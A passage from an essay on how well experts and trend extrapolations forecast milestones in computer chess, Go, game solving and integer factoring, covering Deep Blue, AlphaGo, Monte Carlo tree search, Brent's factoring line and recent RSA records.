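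| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Difference from 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | by 1968 | 29 years early |
| Levy, extrapolation | 1986 | 1994 or 1997 | 3 years early or exact |
| Edmonton poll, median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Edmonton poll, mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Hsu, in the poll | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman, in the poll | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
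| Robert Hyatt, in the poll | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Levy, in the poll | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

These forecasts are not independent, and the later ones were easier because they were made closer to the event. Hsu was also predicting when his own machine would be finished. Even so, the extrapolation and the median answer were made 8 to 11 years before the event, and both were within about three years of its date. But not all forecasters who had seen the curve followed it, and their answers varied by decades.

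Deep Blue's win came in 1997 partly by chance. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. Regan estimates ratings from the quality of the moves, and by this measure Kasparov played the 1997 match at 2,585, give or take 260, compared with his usual level above 2,800. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, wrote in his article with Simon that he had expected Kasparov to win easily. He thought Kasparov was poorly prepared, but considered a human defeat inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007.

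In a 1997 article, Levy ranked Deep Blue only among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Leading programs drew matches with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002 and Kasparov in 2003, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then world champion, 4–2 in 2006. The point at which computers became clearly stronger than the champion can reasonably be dated to about 2005. Against that date, the Edmonton mean looks very accurate and Levy's extrapolation looks about a decade early. A forecast of a rating is easier to judge than a forecast of a match, because a match also depends on preparation, nerves and whether the champion agrees to play.

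### Why the sceptics expected a wall

Doubts about search appeared soon after the curve did. In November 1981 the Usenet post *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) reported Thompson's view that brute force might have hit "a brick wall". Thompson expected a computer champion in 25 to 30 years, between 2006 and 2011. A month later Gillogly, posting as jim (1981), put the theoretical limit for his own program at about 13 plies in *Limitations of brute-force programs*. Reaching that depth would take some 400,000 processors, and he recalled that adding more would run into the speed of light. Deep Blue reached about that depth with a few hundred special-purpose chips, each far faster than the processors of 1981.

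In 1990, while Hsu's team was projecting a rating of 3,400, Hans Berliner and colleagues at the same university concluded from experiments with Hitech that deeper search without more chess knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". They warned that projections had repeatedly overestimated the gain from deeper search. Regan judges that Deep Blue landed between the two projections. The gain did fall short of what Hsu's team projected, but not by enough to prevent Deep Blue's win in 1997.

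Jonathan Schaeffer made a similar argument from checkers. His program Chinook had lost to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in August 1992, by four wins to two in a match scheduled for 40 games. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (1993), Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues argued from anecdotal evidence that additional search eventually stops being worth the extra computation. They believed that checkers was close to this point, and that programs would have to overcome the problem before they could dominate checkers or chess.

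Heinz's results support part of this argument, because each additional ply did add less in chess. But the twelfth ply still gave Fritz 84 rating points, enough to score 62 percent against the eleven-ply version. Checkers was also a poor guide to when chess would reach its limit. Most games between strong checkers players were draws, so deeper search could change few results, whereas chess programs still had several hundred points to gain. Schaeffer and others proved by computer in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Deep Blue also tested more than brute force. Its predecessor already searched critical lines more deeply and had some 120 adjustable evaluation parameters, which the team tuned against 900 master games.

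Hyatt's change of mind is more surprising, because he had written Cray Blitz, the world champion program of 1986, and had seen the effect of speed first-hand. In the 1993 thread he said he had spent a couple of years on the isolated passed pawn, a pawn with no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way. Such a pawn can win the game or be a fatal weakness. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search far enough to do so. In a recent tournament it had created one from a solid position, tied up its pieces defending it and been lucky to draw. He concluded that programs already searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge, which might take until 2010 or 2020 to add.

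The difficulty was real, and Hyatt was also right to doubt that Deep Blue would reach 14 plies. But a program can beat the champion even if it plays some kinds of position poorly, provided it gains more in others. Deeper search also reduces the need for chess knowledge, because the program can calculate more of the outcomes that a shallower search would have to estimate.

Hyatt's own figures implied an earlier date. Two days after his forecast, he wrote that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best machines. Programs gained about 38 points a year in the historical chess data, a rate that would have closed the gap in five to eight years, between 1998 and 2001. That average includes data from after 1993, but a forecaster at the time could have calculated a similar one. Hyatt instead reasoned from the hardest problem he knew, as experts naturally do. His revised forecast was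 much worse than the one it replaced.

Other people in the thread applied the curve directly. Richard Title calculated that a 100 MHz Pentium would be about four times as fast as a 50 MHz 486. That speedup is worth less than one ply, so it would raise a program rated 2,400 to 2,600 at best. This ruled out a win for ordinary home computers in the near future, and he suggested running a top program on a machine with 1,000 processors instead. Steven Edwards had won a $50 bet, made in 1985, that a program would reach 2,400 by the end of 1990. He then bet double or nothing that a computer would reach world champion strength by the end of 1995, and missed by little more than a year.

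### Old and new programs on unequal machines

Matches between programs of different ages can help separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better software. Regan describes a 2014 experiment in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times as fast. According to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), experts valued a doubling of speed at about 50 points in 2004 and at closer to 30 in 2014. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so the speed advantage should have been worth between 170 and 280 points. Ten years of better software added more than that.

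The same article multiplies 50 points per doubling by the nine doublings that Moore's law implies for the 18 years after Deep Blue's win. The resulting 450 points is about the difference in rating between Kasparov and the best program of 2014. This is a reasonable check on the overall trend, but it attributes none of the gain to better software.

Tests that slow a modern program to the speed of older hardware indicate that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would play at a rating of about 3,000 on a home computer from 1997 and would roughly match Kasparov on a 100 MHz machine available in 1994. Even on a faster PC from 1999, it examines about 127,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. The ratings come from a chain of matches in which the program played itself at half speed, so errors may have accumulated. The results leave enough margin that errors of 100 points or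 so would not change the conclusion that the hardware needed to match the champion was on sale before 1997.

The software improved mainly by searching more selectively. Deep Thought had to search about six times as many positions for each extra ply. According to Regan, later programs reduced this factor to below two, chiefly by searching unpromising moves less deeply. A tenfold increase in speed then adds more than three plies instead of 1.3, but each ply is worth less because the program skips more. In *Computer Chess Strength*, a forum member replying to jack512 estimated that an extra ply is worth about 50 points and a doubling in speed 50 to 70. This is higher than the estimate of 30 but well below Newborn's 100.

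Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, attributed the rise of chess machines to a handful of good ideas and "especially" to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. The later experiments suggest that he understated the contribution of software, but they don't show that a programmer in 1994 could have written Stockfish. Programmers now choose the weights in their evaluation functions by testing them in enormous numbers of games, which takes far more computing power than was available then, so some of the improvement in software is a product of faster hardware.

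## Go: forecasts before and after a method that scaled

In 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, a person who had studied Go for a few months could still beat any Go program. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. People had forecast when a program would beat a top Go player both before and after programmers found a scalable algorithm for the game in 2006.

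Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them.

### Why chess methods failed

A Go player has about 200 legal moves on an average turn, and a chess player has about 35. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 14 in Go and about 6 in chess, so a tenfold increase in speed adds less than one ply in Go. According to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to choose one move if it looked 14 plies ahead.

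The larger obstacle was evaluating the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can get a useful estimate by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, a stone's value depends on whether its group is "alive", meaning that the opponent cannot capture it. A single stone can change the answer, and working it out may take another long search. Strong players often see the answer at a glance but cannot state a rule that a programmer could use. Searching deeper only led to more positions that the program could not evaluate, so faster machines did little to improve its play.

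Programmers wrote Go knowledge into their programs by hand. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go recognised some 1,100 patterns of stones and used about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. It narrowed its choice to 5 to 10 serious candidate moves each turn. Fotland told The New York Times that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go".

The results were poor. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. At the US Go Congress in August 1998, a strong amateur gave Fotland's program 29 stones and still won. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* analyses the game.

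### Forecasts without a method

In the same 1997 newspaper article, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. It took less than 19 years. Hut had good evidence that programs were weak, but he could infer little from it about how long they would stay weak.

Not everyone expected Go to need human-like understanding. ChessBase's *Forget chess*, an undated article from the same era, said brute force was far more likely to succeed first, as it had in chess. The article based this only on the analogy with chess, without a performance curve for Go.

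David Levy, who had also forecast the chess result, correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional Go player by 1994. After that, he repeatedly said that programs would not reach world champion level until about 2035. He explained why in the Huffington Post in early 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion but before it played Lee. He cited the number of moves and the fact that experts could not explain why one position was better than another. He saw no way for programmers to make rapid progress if they could not extract this knowledge from strong players.

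Levy said he was wrong because he had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, would take up computer Go. This is only part of the explanation, because Facebook researchers were building a similar program at the time, and a strong program would probably have appeared within a few years without Hassabis. Levy had identified a real obstacle, but he assumed that programmers would have to overcome it by getting experts to explain their moves. AlphaGo learned from the moves in recorded games, without needing experts to explain them.

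His extrapolation for chess was off by at most three years, and his forecast for Go by about 19. The same person made both forecasts, so a difference in general forecasting ability cannot explain the gap. But his personal guess for chess, in the 1989 Edmonton poll, was 17 years late. His guesses were about equally far off in both games, and he did well only when he extended a measured trend, which he did not have for Go.

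### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced *Monte Carlo tree search* in his program Crazy Stone. It estimates the value of a position by playing many random games from it and counting the wins, so the program needs no rule for judging unfinished positions. The program builds a tree of possible moves, starting from the current position, and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

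1. Selection: it follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches the edge.
2. Expansion: it adds a new position there.
3. Random playout: it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Update: it adds the win or loss to the record of every position along the path.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, give the example of a move that leads to wins in 73 percent of playouts while another wins only 54 percent. The program should usually prefer the first, but an early result may be luck, so it also has to keep testing moves it has rarely tried. A common selection rule, published by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in 2006, chooses the move with the highest value of

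w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts through the move, w is how many of them won, N is the total number of playouts from the position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for moves with few playouts.

Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 1,000 playouts. Move A has won 60 percent of its 900 playouts, and move B has won 50 percent of its 100. A scores 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69 and B scores 0.50 + 0.26 = 0.76, so B gets the next playout. B's bonus shrinks as it gets more playouts, so if it keeps winning only half the time, the program returns to A after roughly another hundred.

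When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins, which is safer than playing the one with the highest win rate. A move with 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts is a safer choice than one with 7 wins in 10.

More playouts make the program stronger partly because they reduce the sampling error, which falls with the square root of their number. If one move has a true win rate of 52 percent and another 50 percent, 100 playouts of each give a standard error of about 7 percentage points in the difference, so the program's choice is little better than a coin toss. With 10,000 of each, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the program will nearly always find the better move.

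Sampling alone would soon reach a limit, because random play misjudges positions where a single precise move saves the game. But the tree also grows deeper along the best moves found so far, so sensible moves make up more of each game. With unlimited playouts, the choice converges on the best move. Each additional level of the tree takes several times as many playouts, so strength should rise with the logarithm of compute, as it does in chess.

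Go programs improved quickly. Amateur Go ranks rise through the *kyu* grades to 1 kyu, then continue upwards from 1 *dan*. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu's lecture slides *Games solved* (2013), programs played at 1 to 4 kyu in 2008, 1 dan in 2010 and 3 dan in 2011. In March 2012, the program Zen beat a top-ranked professional with a four-stone handicap. On a smaller 9-by-9 board, the program Fuego beat the leading professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap in August 2009.

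Some of this improvement came from adding Go knowledge back. Schaeffer and colleagues, who included two of Fuego's developers, describe playouts biased towards obvious replies, such as saving stones from immediate capture. A program may also match the area around the last move against a library of small patterns. These additions make the playouts less random and their results more informative, so the ranks don't measure the effect of compute alone.

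### Forecasts once the method existed

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the design of Deep Blue, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years. He wanted to use the brute-force search that had worked in chess, and he explained how fast the machine would need to be.

Hsu first considered how much pruning could shrink Go's search tree. Besides using alpha-beta pruning, a program can try skipping its turn. If its position still looks good after the opponent has moved twice in a row, it can stop searching that line early. Hsu estimated that with both methods, each additional ply would multiply the number of positions by about the fourth root of the number of legal moves, or a little under 4 in Go. A 12-ply search would then examine no more positions than Deep Blue had in chess.

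Judging each final position would still require a separate search to find out which groups were alive. Hsu thought this search might take between 1,000 and a million positions if the program stored and reused its results for different parts of the board. In the worst case, the machine would have to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a 100-fold speedup from a single modern chip, another from combining 480 of them, and a third from ten more years of Moore's law. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions a second, about 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, might be enough.

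AlphaGo beat Lee a year and a half before Hsu's deadline, but Hsu was wrong about the method. He doubted that Monte Carlo techniques would play a significant role in beating the best players, and AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. In its match against the European champion, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu therefore deserves little credit for the calculation behind his date, though his general expectation that search and more compute would succeed was closer to the truth than Hut's pessimism. He was also promoting a project at his own laboratory, which gave him a reason to be optimistic.

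Coulom was more cautious, although he had invented the method that worked. In March 2014 his program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. When asked afterwards how long it would take a program to win without a handicap, Coulom said "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions. It took two years, so Coulom, like Hut, had overestimated the wait by a factor of roughly five.

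Coulom had reasons for caution. Progress had slowed, and Go programmers believed that faster machines would help only up to a point. Some teams brought supercomputers with 2,048 processor cores to the main tournament, while the strongest programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, ran on 64-core machines. Monte Carlo tree search improved with more compute, but it was unclear whether any affordable amount would bring it to the champion's level. Later in 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that programs would "eventually" match the best humans, but gave no date.

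A simple extrapolation did much better. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in programs' strength and estimated that they would overtake the best humans in about four years. He was off by a year at most. If he had repeated the extrapolation during the slowdown of 2013 and 2014, he would probably have got a later date, so his accuracy was partly due to when he made the estimate.

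### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. The policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each legal move. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from human games until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time. The policy network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on positions from the program's games against itself.

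The search still used the four steps above. During selection, the policy network's estimates steered it towards plausible moves, so it spent little time on the rest of the 200 or so possible moves. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. The value network could usefully evaluate an unfinished position, which chess programs had always been able to do but earlier Go programs had not.

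Training took about a month on 50 graphics chips, which run neural network arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors. The single-machine version played on 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, and a larger version spread over many machines used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a private match in October 2015. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017.

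Even after the Fan Hui match, two experienced programmers, Schaeffer and Fotland, underestimated AlphaGo. Both expected Lee to win, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

### A jump or a trend

Many observers saw AlphaGo as a break with the past. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* contrasted a program "coming out of nowhere" with the ten years of work that led to Deep Blue.

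DeepMind rated the single-machine AlphaGo at 2,890 and Crazy Stone at 1,929 on the same Elo scale. That 961-point lead gives AlphaGo an expected score of 99.6 percent against Crazy Stone. AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other leading programs.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before the Lee match, Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo might have been only a few years ahead of schedule. Small teams with modest hardware and little data had produced the earlier trend. Forecasters should have expected a large company with more staff, data and machines to beat it, and could have adjusted the trend for those resources. Brundage thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from a trend adjusted in this way, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends carefully.

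Some of DeepMind's measurements support him. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo's rating was 2,181, only about 250 points above Crazy Stone. AlphaGo clearly gained from compute, since going from 8 to 176 graphics chips raised its rating from 2,890 to 3,140, or about 185 points for each tenfold increase in chips.

However, compute explains only part of the lead. The large version was 1,211 points ahead of Crazy Stone, and the single-machine version was 961 points ahead. A line fitted to the history of Go programs, though a poor fit, gives a gain of 246 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 1,211-point lead would require more than 80,000 times the compute, far more than the difference between DeepMind's machines and those of its rivals.

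The older programs also could have made little use of the extra hardware, because they relied on random playouts, which gained little from graphics chips. Those chips became valuable only once neural networks were part of the search. The new method made a large budget worth spending, and DeepMind had one. I therefore think AlphaGo was a real jump in strength at a given cost, but that its date was much less surprising, at least for anyone who had taken Yamashita's line seriously.

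### Predictions for many games at once

A single forecast may be right by luck, so it helps to look at two larger sets. Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg (1991), in *Which games will survive?*, predicted how strong programs would be in 2000 at 16 games. Van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) made similar predictions for 2010, covering 15 games. The two sets cover 20 different games, because 11 appear in both.

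Each prediction placed a game in one of five categories: solved, better than the world champion, equal to the champion, grandmaster (able to beat most human players) and amateur. Solving a game here means proving the result of perfect play and finding a strategy that achieves it. The table compares the predictions with what happened in the games whose outcomes are clearest.

| Game | Predicted for 2000 | Outcome | Predicted for 2010 | Outcome |
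|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four, Qubic | Solved | Solved before 1990 | – | – |
| Nine Men's Morris, Go-Moku | Solved | Solved by 1995 | – | – |
| Renju | Above champion | Solved in 2000 | – | – |
| Awari | Solved | Missed by 2 years | Solved | Solved in 2002 |
| Checkers | Above champion | Correct | Solved | Solved in 2007 |
| Othello | Above champion | Correct | Solved | Missed by 13 years |
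| Scrabble | Above champion | Correct | Above champion | Correct |
| Chess | Champion | Correct | Above champion | Correct |
| Backgammon | Above champion | About champion level | Above champion | Unclear |
| Go, 9 by 9 | Grandmaster | Missed by about 9 years | Champion | Roughly correct |
| Go, 19 by 19 | Amateur | Correct | Amateur | Correct |

The outcomes come mainly from Tsan-sheng Hsu's slides, Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) and Müller's *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023). Most of the predictions were good, but some were easy because Connect-four and Qubic had already been solved when Allis and colleagues made their forecast.

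The forecasting error for 9 by 9 Go fits the idea that problems without a working method are harder to forecast, since programs reached the predicted level only after Monte Carlo tree search arrived. But the largest error was for Othello, which had a scalable algorithm. Programs already played Othello better than any human by 2000, but no one proved the result of perfect play until 2023, when a search of about 10^18 positions on three supercomputers showed that it is a draw. The forecasters knew the method but misjudged how much compute it would need or when someone would use that much.

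The forecasts for full-size Go count as successes in both years, but only because "amateur" covers everyone from beginners to players close to professional strength. In 2000 the forecasters expected Go programs to still be at amateur level ten years later, and they were, despite improving greatly. A forecast in amateur ranks would have been a much better test.

Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, shows how hard it is to tell when a problem needs a breakthrough. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu, the 2002 forecast was that the 8 by 8 board was unlikely to be solved without fundamental breakthroughs. Researchers solved it in 2009 and, according to Müller, solved the 9 by 9 board in 2012.

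These two sets of predictions cannot show whether errors are generally larger without a working method, because only the two sizes of Go in the table clearly lacked one in 1990, and they are hardly independent of each other. The forecasters and scorers also worked in the field they were judging. Victor Allis had solved Connect-four and later solved Go-Moku, which helped his own prediction come true. Jaap van den Herik helped make both sets of predictions, Jonathan Schaeffer wrote the champion checkers program, and Tsan-sheng Hsu described his scoring of the 2010 set as a personal opinion.

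## How better algorithms upset a forecast

A forecast from a performance curve assumes that people will keep using the same method. If someone finds a better one, they may reach the goal decades before the forecast date. Integer factoring, which means splitting a whole number into its prime factors, is a good test case because the number of digits is an exact measure of difficulty and the records go back decades.

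### RSA-129

Recovering two large primes from their product is much harder than multiplying them. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman based their RSA encryption system on this difference in 1977. That year Scientific American printed a challenge to factor a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. In an often-quoted estimate, Rivest said that factoring a number of about this size would take 40 quadrillion (4 × 10^16) years.

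The number was factored 17 years later, revealing the message "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". About 600 people contributed computing time over the internet between September 1993 and April 1994, according to *Integer factorization records* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Brent's *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (2000) cites an estimate that factoring RSA-129 took 5,000 MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a machine running a million instructions a second. Even a machine that slow would do 4 × 10^16 MIPS-years of work in the 40 quadrillion years Rivest estimated, or 8 trillion times as much as RSA-129 needed. Faster hardware cannot explain this gap, because both figures count total work. A forecaster who accepted Rivest's estimate and assumed that computers would double in speed every 18 months would not have expected a computer to finish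 the job within a year until about 2060.

The difference came from the method. Pollard's rho, which dates from 1975, needs a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the smaller prime factor, or about 10^32 steps for RSA-129. At 100 million steps a second, that would take about 30 quadrillion years, which is close to Rivest's figure, though he may have calculated it differently. The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, a method from the early 1980s that needs roughly 10^18 steps.

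The quadratic sieve looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. Unless N divides x − y or x + y, the greatest common divisor of x − y and N is a factor of N other than 1 and N. For example, if N is 1,649, dividing 41² by N leaves 32, and dividing 43² by N leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by N leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The greatest common divisor of 34 (114 − 80) and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

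For a large N, the program collects many squares whose remainders have only small prime factors. It then solves a huge system of equations to find a set of remainders whose product is a square. The search for suitable remainders, called sieving, is easy to divide among many computers, so volunteers could share the work by email.

### The number field sieve

Remainders with only small prime factors are rare, and they get rarer as the remainders get larger. The number field sieve, developed around 1990, uses algebra to replace each remainder with a pair of much smaller numbers. Both numbers have to split into small primes, but that is still more likely than one large number doing so.

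Leaving out lower-order terms, the two methods need about this many steps:

quadratic sieve: exp( (ln N)^(1/2) · (ln ln N)^(1/2) )

number field sieve: exp( 1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

The value of ln N is about 2.3 times the number of digits in N, while ln ln N rises only from 5.7 at 129 digits to 7.3 at 617. The most important part of each formula is therefore the power of ln N. The running time would grow exponentially with the number of digits if that power were 1, and would be a fixed power of the number of digits, which mathematicians call polynomial time, if it were 0 and ln ln N had a power of 1. A power of 1/3 is between these cases and closer to polynomial time than the quadratic sieve's 1/2. The constant 1.923 also matters because it multiplies the exponent.

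| Digits | Pollard's rho | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 | 10^32 | 6 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^17 |
| 250 | 10^62 | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 617 (2,048 bits) | 10^154 | 10^44 | 10^35 |

A step takes a different amount of work in each method, so the formulas are better for showing how the total work grows than for comparing methods that need similar amounts of it. Brent estimated that the number field sieve becomes faster at about 110 digits, while *Information and Computation* puts the crossover at 120 to 130. RSA-130 took only 1,000 MIPS-years with the number field sieve, a fifth of what the slightly smaller RSA-129 took with the older method.

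The quadratic sieve kept improving after the number field sieve overtook it. According to *CUDA-MPQS* (2026), the quadratic sieve's factoring record rose to 150 digits in June 2025 and to 155 in 2026. The number field sieve had reached 155 digits in August 1999, so a forecaster who followed only the quadratic sieve's progress would have predicted that milestone about 27 years too late.

Refinements to a single method can also upset a forecast. By the formula, factoring the 155-digit number RSA-155 should have taken about 29 times as much computing as factoring RSA-130. It took about 8 times as much, or 8,000 MIPS-years. Much of the reduction came from choosing better starting polynomials for the number field sieve. Brent credits this improvement with a more than tenfold speedup for numbers of 140 to 155 digits. He warned that extrapolating such computing requirements was risky because nobody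 knew how much more the method could be improved.

### Brent's extrapolation

Brent used the formulas for how much work each algorithm takes to decide what to plot against time. For the number field sieve, the logarithm of the work is roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of digits, so if computing power grows exponentially, the cube root of the record's digit count should rise along a straight line. The formula for the elliptic curve method, which is better at finding small factors, has a square root instead, so he plotted the square root of the factor's length.

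The line usually attributed to him for general factoring records is

Y = 13.24 · D^(1/3) + 1928.6

where Y is the year. The constants pass a simple check. They give 2010 for a 768-bit number (232 digits) and 2018 for a 1,024-bit number (309 digits), the same dates that *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm* cites from a forecast made in 2000. For 250 digits, the cube root is 6.30, and 13.24 × 6.30 + 1928.6 gives 2012.

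| Number | Digits | Brent's line | Factored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-200 | 200 | 2006 | May 2005 | 0.7 years early |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 2010 | December 2009 | None |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 2011 | December 2019 | 9 years late |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2012 | February 2020 | 8 years late |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 2013 | September 2026 | 14 years late |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 2014 | September 2026 | 12 to 13 years late |
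| Any 1,024-bit RSA number | 309 | 2018 | Not publicly | Over 8 years late |

LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* gives the dates up to 2020. The line was almost exactly right for ten years, but the record grew by only eight digits in the next ten. For September 2026, the line predicted a record of about 407 digits, while the actual record was 270.

A rival projection was much less accurate. A Rose-Hulman web page, drawing on the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's work on the future of factoring, projected that open projects would factor 1,024-bit numbers in five days by 2004 and 1,280-bit numbers in under 11 days by 2014. The public record was below 664 bits in 2004 and 768 bits in 2014. The projection seems to have assumed far more computing power than any open project assembled. Outsiders can't check the page's projections for covert projects, which may have factored larger numbers than the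 public record.

### Why the records fell behind

Keeping up with Brent's line took more than faster chips. By the formula for computing work, going from 155 digits in 1999 to 232 in 2009 took about 6,000 times the work. Chip speeds that double every 18 months account for a factor of only about 120, so the remaining factor of 50 had to come from larger budgets and better programs. Brent noted that the records of the previous thirty years had depended on new algorithms as well as on Moore's law. Extending a line through those records therefore meant assuming that both would continue.

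No practical successor to the number field sieve has appeared. *Smooth Subsum Search* (2023) attributes recent factoring records mostly to better implementations and hardware, and reports little progress in new practical techniques. Implementations have improved a lot. According to *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys*, the team that factored RSA-240 needed much less computing power than earlier records or Moore's law had suggested.

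Budgets were probably the larger problem. RSA Laboratories withdrew its cash prizes for factoring in 2007, and the later records came mostly from academics using whatever machines they could get. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that factoring RSA-250 took 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines. Engineers had proposed a special-purpose machine that could factor a 1,024-bit number in a year for $10 million with 2003 technology, but nobody is known to have built it. AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* attributes the records to fairly consistent effort, but this fits the years before 2010 much better than the decade after.

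Events in 2026 support this explanation. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260 on graphics chips (GPUs) in about two weeks. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the work took 4,900 GPU-days and would have cost about $414,000. Lu used the number field sieve, adapted the software with help from AI coding agents, and estimated that he had cut the cost of sieving about tenfold. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced the factoring of RSA-896 the same month, in ten days with up to 2,048 GPUs. Weis said the underlying algorithm was not significantly faster. After more than six years without a record, two came within weeks once well-equipped companies took an interest.

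The formula for the work required roughly fits these results. It predicts that RSA-896 needs 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the reported GPU time was about 2.2 times as much, although the chips may have differed. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. That would take 2,048 GPUs a little over five months and cost roughly $28 million at Lu's prices. Solving the equations at the end is harder to divide among machines than the sieving, so the true cost could be higher. Still, reaching Brent's target for 2018 now seems to depend mainly on whether anyone wants to pay for it. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum for RSA keys today, would take about a trillion GPU-years.

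In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time. According to Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026), estimates of the physical qubits (quantum bits) needed to factor a 2,048-bit number fell from about 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025 and to 22,593 in 2026. If the number of usable qubits doubled every year, this 900-fold reduction would by itself bring forward the date when such a number could be factored by almost ten years. But the estimates assume different machines. The latest has not been peer reviewed and comes from Alice & Bob, a company developing the kind of qubit it relies on. That estimate rises to about 45,000 with a less optimistic error rate.

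Attackers may also find an easier problem to solve. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a method that reduces the estimated work of breaking 1,024-bit RSA from 2^80 to 2^65 operations, a factor of about 33,000. The method works only on RSA without the usual padding, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to process billions of chosen numbers. It would not affect a forecast of factoring records, but it could make a forecast of when particular keys become unsafe badly wrong.

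### A sudden jump: discrete logarithms

Unlike progress on factoring, progress on one branch of the discrete logarithm problem came very suddenly. The problem is to find x when given g and g^x in a finite number system. It is hard for much the same reasons as factoring, and some encryption systems rely on that difficulty. The branch covers finite fields of small characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself a small number of times, such as two or three, gives zero.

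From 1984 the best method for these fields had a running-time formula like the number field sieve's, with a power of 1/3. Researchers spent nearly three decades improving the constants. In early 2013 Antoine Joux reduced the power to 1/4. Later that year, in work published in 2014, Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry, Joux and Emmanuel Thomé found a method whose running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows only slightly faster than any fixed power of the number of digits.

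The record went from 923 bits in 2012 to 6,168 bits in May 2013 and 9,234 bits in January 2014. Under the old kind of formula, the first increase would have required more than 10^20 times as much work. Computers that double in speed every 18 months would have needed about a century to become that much faster, so no reasonable error bars around the old trend would have included the 2013 record.

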